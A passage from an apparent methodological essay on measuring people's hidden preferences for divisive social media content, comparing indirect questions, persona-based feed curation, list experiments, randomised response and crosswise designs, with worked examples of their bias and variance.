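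People may also misjudge one another's values because they mostly see what others buy. *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap* (Vukina, Oh and Moschini, 2025) studies California's ban on eggs from caged hens, where voters' choices seemed to conflict with their shopping. The paper explains the difference by treating a purchase as a private good and a vote as a public one. One shopper who pays more for eggs helps very few hens, while a law changes how farmers treat all of them. Someone who sees trolleys full of cheap meat could easily conclude that nobody cares about animals, even where most people would vote to protect them.

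### How much people project

People project to some extent. Psychologists call the tendency to see one's own choices as common the false consensus effect, a term from a 1977 paper by Ross, Greene and House. In one of their studies, they asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Both those who agreed and those who refused thought that most other students would make the same choice they had.

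Such a difference can arise without self-deception or hidden desire. Suppose a person has no idea how many people like hostile posts and considers every percentage from 0 to 100 equally likely. If they then count their own preference as evidence about one person, the rules of probability imply that their best estimate should rise from 50 per cent to two-thirds if they like such posts and fall to one-third if they don't. In the formula, this person has a weight *w* of one-third and a belief *b* of 50 per cent.

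People who all reasoned like this would give misleading answers even if they were honest. If 10 per cent of people like hostile posts, the average estimate would be about 37 per cent, and a researcher who trusted the indirect question would think that most people who like hostile posts were hiding it. If 90 per cent like them, the average estimate would be about 63 per cent, and people would seem to be exaggerating their own taste for hostility. The gap would disappear only at 50 per cent. Rare preferences therefore tend to look underreported whether or not anyone is embarrassed about them.

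An indirect question about a sensitive topic is useful only if people project the view they conceal, whereas the students with the advertising boards projected choices they had made openly. Someone who knows they enjoy political pile-ons might project that enjoyment, but someone who sincerely believes they hate pile-ons may project that belief and so give the flattering answer to both the direct and the indirect question. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that questions about a third person could help when people misreport to protect their self-image, but they find little evidence on whether such questions work.

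Researchers could estimate the weight on a neutral topic, where people have no reason to lie, by asking people who hold a view and people who don't how common it is. If people who like long videos think that 60 per cent of users like them, and everyone else thinks that 40 per cent do, the weight is the difference, 0.2. The weight may be different for political insults, but even a figure borrowed from a neutral topic would be better than the usual assumption of 1. Researchers could also tell a random half of respondents what other users actually want. If that half's indirect answers are much closer to the figure they were given than the other half's are, respondents were mostly predicting what others want.

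### Mistaken beliefs about other users

When people aren't projecting, the accuracy of their answers to the indirect question depends on their knowledge of others, which seems poor on this subject. In 1983 the sociologist W. Phillips Davison described the third-person effect, people's tendency to think that the media influence others more than themselves. Someone who believes this may say that other users can't resist angry posts but that they themselves can.

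In three studies, 1,090 Americans also consistently and substantially overestimated how many social media users post harmful content (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025, *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*). Participants didn't realise that a small, prolific group produces most of it, according to PsyPost's *Americans systematically overestimate how many social media users contribute to harmful online*. The studies covered only two types of harmful behaviour on two platforms.

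These results are about posting, so they don't directly show that people overestimate how much others want to see divisive content. But someone who sees hostile posts every day, and thinks that a large share of users write them, will probably also assume that many people like them. Respondents in the survey by Rathje and colleagues also believed that divisive posts tend to go viral, which would suggest a large and willing audience.

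Suppose that in a hypothetical survey about feeds, half of users want some divisive content but only 46.5 per cent say so when asked directly. This 3.5-point shortfall is the typical underreporting found in list experiments. Suppose also that half of respondents project their own preferences onto the typical user, and that 70 per cent of the others say the typical user wants such content. The indirect question would then find 60 per cent, which is 10 points too high. A researcher who took the 13.5-point gap between the two questions as a measure of social desirability bias would overstate that bias almost fourfold.

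Beliefs can be wrong in the other direction too. Bursztyn and colleagues warn of pluralistic ignorance, in which people systematically misperceive what their peers do or think. If everyone in a group enjoys mocking clips but pretends to find them distasteful, each member may think they are the only one who enjoys them. Answers to an indirect question would then understate how much the group likes the clips.

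The same uncertainty applies to *Underreporting of AI use* (Ling, Kale and Imas, 2026), which surveyed 338 university students. As Imas explains in *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (Chicago Booth Review), about 60 per cent admitted to using AI, but the figure was almost 90 per cent when they answered about other students. The most common answer about their own use was zero to one day a week, while the median answer for others was four to five. The researchers suspect that students are ashamed, but KQED points out that they may be underreporting their own use, overestimating other people's, or both. Records of actual use could settle this for AI tools, but no record could establish how many people really want divisive posts.

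Surveys of bribery have used indirect questions for years, asking managers how much "a typical firm in your line of business" pays to officials. *Can Indirect Questioning Induce Honest Responses on Bribery Experience Surveys*, on the Global Anticorruption Blog, quotes this wording and expresses some scepticism about how well it works. The World Bank's business surveys also ask about other firms. Clarke (2024) notes that researchers can't know whether managers answer with their own firm in mind or from their beliefs about others, and that the evidence on whether such questions make people more candid is mixed.

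Researchers have often judged a new wording by whether it produces a higher estimate of the sensitive behaviour. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Against the “More-Is-Better” Principle in Corruption Survey Design* objects that a new wording may also raise the estimate by changing what people understand or are able to answer, which adds a different error. This objection is especially strong for indirect questions about feeds, because people's beliefs about what others want are likely to be wrong in a direction that raises the estimate, just as greater candour would.

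A more cautious approach uses the indirect question only to adjust answers to the direct one. *Measuring corruption in presence of reticent respondents* describes a survey of 382 new firms in Madagascar in which researchers used an indirect question to identify managers who seemed reluctant to talk about bribes, and then corrected the answers to a direct question. The final estimate describes the respondents' own firms, but it still depends on distinguishing reluctant managers from those who have a different opinion of their competitors.

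Bursztyn and colleagues describe a variant that asks about other people's honesty. Some participants estimate how many others "would say that they agree" with a policy, and the rest estimate how many "would truly agree". When the two sets of answers are similar, researchers have inferred that social desirability bias is small. If participants overestimate how many people agree, that should affect both sets of answers, so the comparison avoids that problem. But the comparison measures how much bias participants think there is, and they could be wrong about that as well.

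### Friends, neighbours and elections

Social-circle questions ask respondents for actual information about their friends, relatives or colleagues, such as how those people intend to vote. Gregori, de Jong and Pieters, in *Proven and New Survey Techniques to Obtain Sensitive Information from Consumers*, group these questions with other indirect ones and report that they improved polling for the 2016 US presidential election. The study behind this claim, published by Galesic and colleagues in 2018, found that people's reports about their social circles predicted election results more accurately than their own voting intentions did.

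Haire needed people to project, with *w* close to 1. Pollsters who ask about social circles instead need *w* to be close to 0 and people's beliefs about those circles to be accurate, because a respondent who assumes that their friends vote as they do adds no new information.

When respondents do know how their friends will vote, the method in effect enlarges the sample. If *n* respondents each report on *k* friends, and the votes of friends in the same circle have a correlation of ρ, the answers are worth about

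nk / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent voters. With 1,000 respondents, ten friends each and a correlation of 0.3, that is about 2,700, as long as few people appear in more than one circle. The friends may also include people who would never answer a poll. So social-circle questions can improve a forecast even if every respondent is completely candid, and their success in elections is not evidence that people reveal their own hidden views when they talk about others.

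The "neighbour" polls of 2024 had a similar aim. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, a French trader who bet heavily on Donald Trump suspected that some Trump supporters were reluctant to tell pollsters the truth, so he commissioned polls that asked people whom they expected their neighbours to support. Trump won and the trader's bets paid off, but a single election can't show that the method is better. The answers also couldn't distinguish people who were concealing their own support for Trump from people who had noticed Trump signs on their street.

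Bursztyn and colleagues advise researchers to define the group precisely, for example as "your close friends", and note that the method works best when respondents know the group well and its members are alike. A question for a survey about feeds might be, "How many of your five closest friends would want to see more posts like this one?" Respondents could probably answer this better than a question about the typical user, because they know their friends.

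But it's easier to know how friends vote than what they enjoy reading. People talk about elections, and some put up signs, but they mostly scroll in private, and their friends mainly see the posts they choose to share. Friends who pretend to dislike hostile posts will mislead the respondent, whose answer will then reflect the friends' own social desirability bias.

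## Curating a feed for a third-party persona

A persona task asks respondents to choose posts for an invented person. Like a question about the typical user, it lets them choose hostile posts without admitting to wanting any themselves. Unlike that question, it doesn't require them to guess how common a taste is, because they have only one person to think about. Kim and colleagues built their interviews around such a task, partly in the hope of reducing social desirability bias.

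### Inside the interviews

The 20 participants were aged 19 to 24. Eight were Democrats, six were independents, four were Republicans and two gave another affiliation. Each met one or two researchers on Zoom for about an hour and received $40. The researchers recorded the conversation and the shared screen, but participants could leave their cameras off.

Participants began by picking one of three personas:

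| Persona | Age and politics | Habits on social media |
|---|---|---|
| The Activist | 24, liberal Democrat | Often posts about social issues and encourages thoughtful discussion |
| The Free Thinker | 18, independent or undecided | Curious but cautious, sometimes shares political news from various sources, open to talking with all sides |
| The Young Conservative | 21, conservative Republican | Regularly posts about conservative values and joins discussions about preserving traditions |

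Participants spent about ten minutes imagining an ideal feed for this person and naming aloud the values that should guide it. They then took the role of a recommendation system's designer and had about 23 minutes to rank or discard 15 real Facebook posts on an online whiteboard, explaining their choices as they worked. The posts were of the same types as in the survey. Four randomly chosen posts carried tags such as "Your friend liked" to suggest that they came through the persona's social circle.

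Finally, the researchers showed participants a feed ranked by the total engagement each post had received on Facebook and asked how it differed from their own.

### How the curated feeds differed

To compare each curated feed with the engagement ranking, Kim and colleagues used rank-biased overlap, a measure that gives the most weight to the top of a list. Let A₁ be 1 if the two lists have the same first post and 0 if they don't, let A₂ be the share of posts that their top twos have in common, and so on. Then

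overlap = (1 − r)(A₁ + rA₂ + r²A₃ + …)

where *r*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the lower places count. Lists with nothing in common score 0.

On average, the curated feeds overlapped with the engagement ranking less than random feeds did, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation (t = −2.819, p = 0.01, d = −0.669). This suggests that participants avoided the most popular posts, but chance overlap is already low. A random ranking of 15 posts shares an average of only 1.7 of its top five with the top five of any other ranking. On that simpler count, a gap of two-thirds of a standard deviation would be about 0.6 of a post.

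The curated feeds also had more trustworthy outlets at the top, according to the rating services NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check. The curated feeds leaned left, while the engagement ranking leaned right. Kim and colleagues did not measure how divisive the feeds were, though some participants clearly considered hostility. One would allow the persona some entertainment, but not "throwing insults back and forth". Another hesitated over a post that seemed accurate but likely to promote "negative vitriol between the parties".

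Eleven participants named accuracy or trustworthiness as a value, nine named information or education, seven relevance and five entertainment. They also talked a lot about balance between political perspectives, and some wanted to keep inflammatory or very negative posts out of the persona's feed. The interviewers may have influenced these answers, because their script included a discussion of values such as relevance, diversity, trustworthiness and educational value. Four of the six values Kim and colleagues report were therefore in the script, but entertainment, which participants mentioned least, was not.

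Four participants produced feeds that resembled the engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose because they were thinking like a social media company, and one explained that "my goal is to get them to stay on the website". The other two wanted educational and trustworthy posts but knew too little about American politics and news outlets to recognise them. A curated feed therefore depends on how people understand the task and what they know about the sources, as well as on what they value. Three of these four participants were Republicans, but the whole sample included only four Republicans, which is too few to draw conclusions about Republicans in general.

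Kim and colleagues treat the difference between the two kinds of feed as a gap between stated and revealed preferences. But the engagement ranking reflected the behaviour of everyone who had reacted to the posts on Facebook, not what the participants themselves would have clicked on. Total engagement also depends on how many people see a post, so a dull post from a page with millions of followers can outrank a popular one from a small page. The comparison therefore shows that 20 young adults would order posts differently from the Facebook public, which they might have done even if their stated preferences perfectly matched what they click on.

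Participants were mostly more satisfied with their own feeds than with the engagement ranking, which they described as a "war zone" and as "tearing everybody apart". But they had just spent 23 minutes building their feeds and explaining the merits to the person who then asked them for the comparison.

### Did the persona make people more candid?

Kim and colleagues argue that the persona reduced social desirability bias by letting participants speak more openly, since they didn't have to judge their own feeds or posting habits. They acknowledge that the persona may also have made the answers less reflective of how participants think about their own feeds. They add that true preferences may be impossible to determine, and that their findings describe how people reason in a simplified setting with time to reflect.

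Their reason for using personas is plausible, but the study doesn't test it. Testing it would have required a second group who curated the same posts for themselves. The closest comparison is with an earlier task, in which participants divided coins among posts for their own ideal feeds. Those allocations matched the curated feeds more closely than they matched the engagement ranking. This could mean that the persona made little difference, or that participants gave respectable answers both times.

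Several features of the interviews encouraged respectable answers. Participants had to justify their choices to a researcher, so anyone who kept a post because they enjoyed its insult had to admit that or give a better reason. They also had a good idea of what the study was about, because the researchers had asked them in a survey, a week or less before the interview, why they engaged with content that they had given few coins. Having to explain this probably made them more inclined to show better judgement in the interview.

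The researchers interviewed only people with a gap between their coins and their engagement. This excluded people who openly give several coins to partisan posts and then engage only with those posts. Such people are the most likely to put hostile posts in a feed without embarrassment.

Letting participants choose a persona probably made it a weaker disguise for their own preferences. One participant said of the persona, "I feel similar." People who choose someone like themselves know more about what that person might enjoy, but they may also feel that the persona's feed reflects on them.

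The persona descriptions also matter. The Activist encourages thoughtful discussion and the Free Thinker is open to dialogue, so a feed without insults is the natural choice for either. None of the three is described as enjoying political fights. Even a participant who enjoyed such fights and felt no pressure to hide it could have left out the hostile posts to fit these descriptions.

### What would they want, and what should they see?

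In a persona task, "What would this person want?" calls for a prediction, while "What should this person see?" calls for a judgement about what is good for them. Medical ethicists make a similar distinction when patients can't decide for themselves. A relative may have to choose the treatment the patient would have wanted or the one that is best for the patient, and these can differ.

Asking people to predict what a persona would want to see could make them more candid if they draw on their own tastes, including those they wouldn't admit to. Asking what the persona should see elicits a norm, much like asking whether divisive content should go viral. People's honest answers may differ from what they want for themselves, just as a smoker may refuse to buy cigarettes for a friend.

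Kim and colleagues mostly asked participants for an "ideal" feed based on the values that should guide it, and say they wanted normative judgements rather than personal preferences. They describe the personas as prompts for reflection, not stand-ins for the participants. This is a reasonable way to study what young adults think a feed ought to contain, but it weakens the claim about bias, because a task that isn't meant to measure people's own preferences can't provide a less biased measure of them.

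The participants sometimes predicted what the persona would want and sometimes prescribed what they should see. One discarded a post because "I don't know if they would care about that", while another left out dark topics because "I don't think they need to deal with something like this". The two who were thinking like a company also considered what would keep the persona on the site.

Asking what the persona would want can produce a very different result from asking what the persona should see. Suppose a person would candidly choose four hostile posts out of ten for their own feed, but would report only three out of embarrassment. They think people like the persona want six, and that nobody should see more than one. If they give equal weight to their own candid taste and their view of the persona, they will predict that the persona wants five and say that the persona should see two or three.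 The second answer contains no more hostile posts than the embarrassed answer about themselves, even though they have said nothing false.

The same distinction may help explain why two studies differ on echo chambers. Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users which tweets they wanted for themselves, and the users favoured their own side. Kim and colleagues' participants, choosing for someone else, kept a mix of left- and right-leaning sources similar to the engagement ranking's. One participant wanted the persona "not to be stuck in a preconception that they're the good guys". Kim and colleagues conclude that ranking by stated preferences need not create echo chambers. But people may want a stranger to hear both sides without wanting that for themselves. The persona may not be the cause, though, because the studies also differ in other ways. For example, Kim and colleagues deliberately balanced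 their set of 15 posts.

### Choosing for a friend

The clearest evidence that prediction and prescription differ comes from dilemmas about risk. In *I can take the risk, but you should be safe*, Stone, Choi and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 270 students to choose for themselves, choose for a friend or predict the friend's choice. The friend was a real person the student had named as having similar beliefs and values. Eight dilemmas were about physical safety, such as whether to take a pill to stay awake for studying, and four were about romance.

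The researchers selected these dilemmas with the help of 309 other students, who described how they would act and how their "ideal self" would act:

| Type of dilemma | Risky choices by the actual self | Risky choices by the ideal self |
|---|---|---|
| Physical safety | 43 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Romance | 34 per cent | 63 per cent |

Students therefore admired caution about safety and boldness in romance. In the main experiment, those who decided for a friend moved towards the admired option. They were more cautious for the friend than for themselves in the safety dilemmas, and bolder in the romantic ones. Those who only predicted the friend's decision gave answers that did not differ significantly from their own choices.

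In a second experiment, on public health, participants predicted that a friend would take more risks than they would, but still made more cautious decisions for the friend. Stone and colleagues conclude that people who decide for others follow what society values, whatever they expect the other person to do.

If this extends to feeds, asking people what a persona should see will make their answers more respectable, while asking what the persona would want may bring their answers close to what they choose for themselves. But the students in this experiment may also have chosen politely for themselves, in which case predictions that match their choices are no more candid.

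Advice changes in a similar way. In *Idealistic Advice and Pragmatic Choice*, Danziger, Montal and Barkan (2012) asked students to pick a partner for an important assignment. One candidate was punctual, and the other made people comfortable expressing their opinions but was sometimes late. Of those choosing for themselves, 52 per cent picked the pleasant partner, while 76 per cent of those advising another student recommended that partner. Advisers took some account of the other student's preference. When told that he preferred the punctual partner, 50 per cent still recommended the pleasant one, compared with 70 per cent when he preferred the pleasant one.

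Danziger and colleagues think that advisers see a problem from further away, and so give more weight to principles than to practical drawbacks. In another experiment, 81 students advised a graduate who had to choose between a well-paid job and medical school, his old dream. Of those who first imagined what they would advise, 75 per cent recommended medical school, compared with 54 per cent of those who first imagined what they would do in his place. Apparently advisers don't consider what they would do themselves unless prompted.

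A researcher could use the same prompt in a persona task, by asking people to imagine their own feed before they curate the persona's. This would probably make the two feeds more similar, but it would also remind people of their own tastes, which the persona was meant to avoid bringing up.

People asked to predict someone else's choice may not do so, since their own taste and their judgement about what is best can both affect the answer. Chicago Booth's *Why We're So Bad at Making Choices for Others* describes a study that tracked people's mouse movements as they chose for someone whose preferences they could learn. They often moved the cursor towards the option they wanted for themselves before correcting course. They also tended to pick what they thought the recipient should choose to earn the most points.

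People may also weigh conflicting wishes differently depending on whose they are. In *Advance Medical Decision-Making Differs Across First- and Third-Person Perspectives*, Toomey, Lewis and colleagues asked whether a treatment preference that someone expressed while mentally capable should override a contrary one expressed after serious cognitive decline. People judged this differently for themselves than for a friend or stranger. A persona who clicks on angry posts but says they want fewer has a milder conflict of the same kind, and participants might resolve it differently for the persona than for themselves.

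### Imposing one's own ideals

People who can restrict someone else's choices often do. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, had 303 people in Cologne decide which payments a later participant could choose from. One menu had three options: €15 in six months; €3 now and €10 in six months; or €5 now and €1 in six months. The people deciding could withhold any options as long as they left at least one, and they could also give advice. They had nothing to gain, but each had a one-in-four chance of affecting a real person.

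Across the menus, they withheld the least patient option in 33 per cent of cases, the middle one in 12 per cent and the most patient one in 5 per cent. When they imposed a restriction, they said it made the other person better off in 65 per cent of cases. Ambuehl and colleagues suggest two ways in which people might use themselves as a guide:

- **Projecting mistakes.** People assume that others share their weaknesses and try to protect them. Those who choose impatiently for themselves should then be stricter with others.
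- **Projecting ideals.** People assume that others share their values, or ought to. Those who choose patiently for themselves should then be stricter.

The results fit the projection of ideals. Among people who restricted choices at all, the most patient let others take about €1 less right away than the least patient did. When they had to pick a single option for the other person, the difference was about €1.60.

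This is partly good news for persona tasks because it suggests that people's choices for others are related to their choices for themselves. People who like hostile posts may put more of them in a persona's feed than people who don't, in which case researchers could compare the two groups even if both included too few. But Kim and colleagues selected people who had engaged with content they said they didn't want. Such people might leave that content out of the persona's feed, to live up to an ideal or to protect the persona from a weakness they share, and the feed then wouldn't reveal their attraction to it.

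In the same experiment, predictions differed widely from prescriptions. The people who had restricted others' choices expected others to take an average of €1.47 immediately if left alone, but gave them €0.88 when choosing for them. On two of the same menus, all participants together took an average of €0.97 for themselves and predicted that others would take €1.93. Unlike the students who predicted a similar friend's choices, they expected strangers to behave worse than they did themselves. Participants who think poorly of people like the persona may therefore include too many hostile posts when they predict its choices.

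Their predictions also depended on their own tastes. The least patient participants predicted that others would immediately take €1.30 more than the most patient participants predicted, which is another example of the false consensus effect.

What people know about the recipient matters too. In some rounds, the organisers learned whether the other person was patient or impatient and whether that person was happy about it. They let happily impatient people take about 31 cents more right away than people who regretted their impatience. Kim and colleagues' personas came with political views and posting habits, but participants didn't learn whether the personas enjoyed arguments or regretted reading them. Adding a sentence about this to each persona could change the feeds considerably.

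Asking what the persona would want after careful thought may not help, since people tend to expect such thought to lead others to their own views. In *Paternalism and Deliberation* (2025), participants set rules for other people's risky choices and could impose a waiting period. They believed that, with time, the average person would take less risk and come closer to what the rule-setters considered ideal.

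### Party stereotypes

A persona has few real characteristics, so participants have to fill in the rest from what they believe about similar people. Ahler and Sood (2017), in *The Parties in our Heads*, found large errors in such beliefs about party supporters. In March 2015 they asked 1,000 Americans what share of each party belonged to groups associated with it:

| Group | Average estimate (per cent) | Actual share (per cent) |
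|---|---|---|
| Democrats who are gay, lesbian or bisexual | 32 | 6 |
| Democrats who belong to a union | 39 | 11 |
| Democrats who are black | 42 | 24 |
| Republicans who earn over $250,000 a year | 38 | 2 |
| Republicans aged 65 or over | 39 | 21 |
| Republicans who are evangelical | 42 | 34 |

People were wrong about their own party, but they made larger errors about the other one. Democrats overestimated the Democratic groups' shares of the party by an average of 214 per cent, and Republicans overestimated them by 306 per cent. For seven of the eight groups in the survey, the people who followed politics most closely made the largest errors.

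These errors are about who supports a party, but they probably also affect guesses about what supporters like to read, because people infer opinions from group membership. In another survey, people with the most exaggerated picture of a party's make-up also thought that more of its supporters took the party's line on policy. Partisans rated the other party's supporters as less extreme when Ahler and Sood told them the true shares for that party. A participant who imagines the Young Conservative as a caricature may add angry posts that an actual young conservative would scroll past.

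Kim and colleagues probably reduced this problem by letting participants choose a persona, since most people know more about their own side. Assigning personas at random would break the link between participants and personas, but many people would then have to curate for someone they know mainly by reputation. A researcher could avoid both difficulties by assigning each participant a persona who shares their politics.

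Paying people to be accurate may not correct their stereotypes. In an online experiment, Ahler and Sood offered some participants a bonus of five cents for each estimate within five percentage points of the truth, on top of 25 cents for completing the survey. These participants' estimates were just as biased as everyone else's, which suggests that people believed what they said.

### A trial of three instructions

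To find out whether personas make people more candid, researchers could randomly assign participants to one of three instructions for the same posts:

| Group | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Self | Choose the ten posts you would most like to see in your own feed. |
| Predicted persona | Choose the ten posts Sam would most like to see in their feed. |
| Prescribed persona | Choose the ten posts you think Sam should see. |

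Each participant might choose from 40 posts, half of them hostile. Each hostile post would be paired with a civil one on the same topic, from the same political side and a similar source. Other people would classify the posts beforehand, so participants would never have to label anything divisive. The trial would admit people whether or not their stated preferences matched what they clicked on. Sam, the persona, would have the same age and politics as the participant, and the description of Sam wouldn't mention whether Sam likes discussion or argument.

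Comparing the number of hostile posts in the three groups would show whether the instruction changes people's choices, but not whether it makes them more candid. Extra hostile posts for Sam could reflect a low opinion of Sam instead of a hidden taste for hostility. The trial therefore also needs to vary privacy, with half of each group answering anonymously online and the other half explaining their choices aloud to an interviewer, as Kim and colleagues' participants did.

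What people believe about Sam should be much the same whether or not anyone is listening, while embarrassment should increase with an audience. If the persona protects people from embarrassment, the interviewer should have less effect on choices for Sam than on choices for oneself:

protection = (self in private − self with interviewer) − (Sam in private − Sam with interviewer)

Suppose people choose 3.5 hostile posts for themselves in private and 2.5 with an interviewer, and predict 4.5 for Sam in private and 4.2 with an interviewer. The interviewer's presence lowers the number by one post for people's own feeds but by only 0.3 for Sam's, so asking about Sam reduces the interviewer's effect by 0.7 posts. Even in private, people predict one more hostile post for Sam than they choose for themselves. That difference could come from their beliefs about Sam or from a wish to protect their self-image,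 and this comparison can't separate the two.

Other results would point to different conclusions:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The interviewer reduces hostile posts equally for oneself and for predicted Sam | The persona offers no protection from embarrassment |
| The interviewer makes no difference in any group | People weren't embarrassed in front of the interviewer, so there was nothing for the persona to protect against |
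| Prescribed Sam gets fewer hostile posts than participants choose for themselves, even in private | Asking what someone should see draws out a norm |
| Predicted and prescribed Sam get the same feed | Participants ignored the difference in wording, or think that people want what is good for them |

The posts should also vary in something harmless, such as length, as a neutral check like the one Fisher used for indirect questions. If an interviewer also changed how many long posts people chose, the interviewer would be affecting more than people's willingness to admit to liking insults. The trial would need hundreds of people in each group, far more than an interview study can manage, so trained staff would have to hold short, standard conversations instead of hour-long ones.

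Giving the choices real consequences would make the comparison stronger. Researchers could tell participants in the self group that a browser extension would show them more posts like the ones they chose for the next week. Participants who answered politely would then get a feed they enjoyed less. For the other two groups, the description of Sam could be based on a real volunteer who would receive the feed, as in the payment experiment in Cologne. Participants making predictions could earn a bonus for matching what the volunteer had privately chosen. Even if the bonus did not make their guesses more accurate, it would make clear that their task was to predict what Sam would choose, not what Sam ought to read.

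## Weighing noise against bias

A method that removes all social desirability bias can still give worse estimates than a direct question, because it may be much noisier. The noise that a persona task will add is hard to predict. For methods that hide individual answers, though, the noise follows from the design, and researchers have checked several of these methods against the truth.

### Counting statements on a list

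In a list experiment, a researcher randomly splits respondents into two groups and asks how many statements on a list are true of them. One group might see these four:

- I watch cooking videos most days.
- I follow at least one sports team.
- I have muted a friend who posts too often.
- I pay to subscribe to somebody's channel.

The other group sees the same four and a fifth: "I enjoy posts that insult politicians I dislike." Everyone answers with a number only. Suppose the average is 1.62 for the short list and 2.07 for the long one. Chance alone decided who saw which list, so the groups should be alike, and the extra 0.45 should come from the fifth statement. The researcher would conclude that 45 per cent of people enjoy such posts:

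estimated share = average count on the long list − average count on the short list

This is right on average if people count the fifth statement honestly and if seeing it does not change their answers to the others. The second assumption could easily fail here. Someone who has just read about insulting politicians may think of friends who post too much about politics and count the third statement when they otherwise wouldn't.

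The list also fails to protect people for whom all five statements are true, because answering "five" reveals that the sensitive one applies to them. Researchers therefore mix common habits with rare ones, so that few people will answer "five".

### Fourteen times the variance

The direct question has little noise. If it finds a share π on average and *N* people answer, the variance of the estimate is

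π(1 − π)/(N − 1)

which is a shorter way of writing the formula that Blair and colleagues give. For a list experiment with two equal groups, their formula is

[π*(1 − π*) + 4V + 4C]/(N − 1)

Here π* is the true share, *V* is the variance of the counts on the short list, and *C* is the covariance between those counts and the sensitive preference. *C* is positive if people with high counts are more likely to hold the preference.

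Across the experiments that Blair and colleagues collected, *V* averaged 0.75 and *C* averaged 0.025. Suppose the true share is 50 per cent, the direct question has a bias of 10 points, and 2,000 people take part. The numerator is then 0.24 in the direct formula and 3.35 in the list formula. Dividing by 1,999 and taking square roots gives standard errors of 1.10 points for the direct question and 4.09 points for the list. The list has about 14 times the variance, so it would need about 28,000 people to be as precise as the direct question is with 2,000.

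About nine-tenths of the list's variance comes from the term 4V, which reflects differences in how many cooking videos people watch and how many teams they follow, and is unrelated to insults. The formula covers only the noise from randomly assigning people to lists. Drawing the respondents from a larger population adds a little more noise, which would raise the standard error to about 4.24 points.

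Adding the squared bias gives the total error. The table assumes 2,000 people and a list that works perfectly:

| Bias of the direct question | Mean squared error, direct | Mean squared error, list | Square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 101.2 | 16.8 | 10.1 and 4.1 points |
| 3 points | 10.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 and 4.1 points |

The list is far more accurate when the bias is 10 points, but the direct question is more accurate when the bias is 3 points. According to *Errata on Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, the two are equally accurate at a bias of 5.6 points with 1,000 people and 3.9 points with 2,000.

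For a true share near 50 per cent, the formulas imply that the list becomes the better choice once the sample exceeds about 3.1/δ², where δ is the bias as a proportion. This threshold is about 310 people for a bias of 10 points, 2,500 for 3.5 points (the typical bias from the list experiments), and 7,750 for 2 points.

Many published studies are too small by this standard. Blair and colleagues judge that in 98 of their 264 experiments, a direct question would probably have come closer to the truth. Showing that a bias exists takes even more respondents, because the researcher has to compare two estimates that both contain error. With 1,000 respondents, the bias must exceed 16 points for the study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. A null result from a survey of that size is therefore weak evidence that people are candid about their feeds.

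### Double lists and combined estimates

A double list experiment is an easy way to reduce the noise because it uses each person twice. Everyone answers two lists with different harmless statements. A random half see the sensitive statement on list A and the rest see it on list B, so each person is in the long-list group once and the short-list group once. Averaging the two estimates cuts the variance by about half. With 2,000 people, that lowers the standard error to 2.9 points and the break-even bias from 3.9 to about 2.7 points.

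*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) reports a double list with several checks. A test found no sign that the sensitive statement changed people's answers to the others. Only about 1 per cent of people gave the highest possible count on a list with the sensitive statement, which would reveal their answer to it. But the estimate was 6.7 points higher on average when the list came second instead of first. The interval runs from −3.6 to 17.2 points, so the difference could be chance or a real effect of practice. A difference of that size would matter when measuring a bias of 3 or 4 points.

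Researchers can also combine a list with other information. The table uses the reductions in variance that Blair and colleagues report, and applies them to a survey of 2,000 people:

| Design | Reduction in variance | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard list | None | 4.1 |
| List with an endorsement experiment | 12 per cent | 3.8 |
| List with a direct question | 12 to 50 per cent | 3.8 to 2.9 |
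| Double list | 50 per cent | 2.9 |
| Better choice of harmless statements | 40 to 55 per cent | 3.2 to 2.7 |
| List with known totals | 88 per cent | 1.4 |

The largest reduction in bias came from a study of support for an anti-abortion ballot measure, where the researchers could compare survey answers with the actual vote. Researchers who study feeds can't make this comparison because nobody knows how many people really want divisive posts.

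Combining the list with a direct question is more practical. The researcher asks everyone directly and takes every "yes" at face value, then uses the list only to estimate how many of the remaining people hold the preference. If 46.5 per cent say yes and the list gives an estimate of 6.5 per cent for the rest, the combined estimate is 46.5 + 53.5 × 0.065, or about 50 per cent. The list adds noise to the estimate for only about half the sample. The method assumes that nobody falsely says yes, but a partisan might do so with friends looking on.

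Researchers can reduce noise in a list experiment at no extra cost by choosing harmless statements so that people who agree with one tend to disagree with another. For example, a list might pair "I mostly use social media in the morning" with "I mostly use social media at night". Nearly everyone will count one of the two, so together they add little noise.

### Dice and birthdays

Randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, hides answers by letting chance decide what some people say, as the die did in the German experiment on running shoes. In one version, respondents privately roll a die before answering "Do you enjoy posts that insult politicians you dislike?" They say "yes" if they roll a 1 and "no" if they roll a 6, whatever the truth. Otherwise they answer honestly. The researcher knows how many forced answers to expect:

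estimated share = (share of "yes" answers − 1/6)/(2/3)

If 30 per cent say yes, the estimate is (0.300 − 0.167)/0.667, or 20 per cent.

Dividing by two-thirds increases any random error by half, so the variance is 2.25 times what it would be without the die. With 2,000 people and a true share of 50 per cent, the standard error is 1.7 percentage points. Better protection for respondents increases the variance further. If only half of the answers were honest, it would be four times what it would be without the die.

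The crosswise model gets rid of the die. Respondents consider two questions together, such as:

- Do you enjoy posts that insult politicians you dislike?
- Is your mother's birthday in January or February?

They report only whether their two answers are the same or different. If *p* is the share of people whose mothers have such a birthday, then

estimated share = (share of "same" answers + p − 1)/(2p − 1)

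With *p* at 0.162 and 63.5 per cent answering "same", the estimate is (0.635 + 0.162 − 1)/(0.324 − 1), or 30 per cent. With 2,000 people, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points.

In theory, both methods look much better than a list, but their formulas work only if people follow the instructions. The crosswise model also needs the right value for *p* and no link between the birthday and the preference. Tilburg University's *How to prevent social desirability bias in surveys* describes a variant whose innocent question is about the respondent, such as whether they have ever bought products online. The researchers use people's answers to other questions to work out what the hidden answers probably were.

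### "Yes" answers from people with nothing to hide

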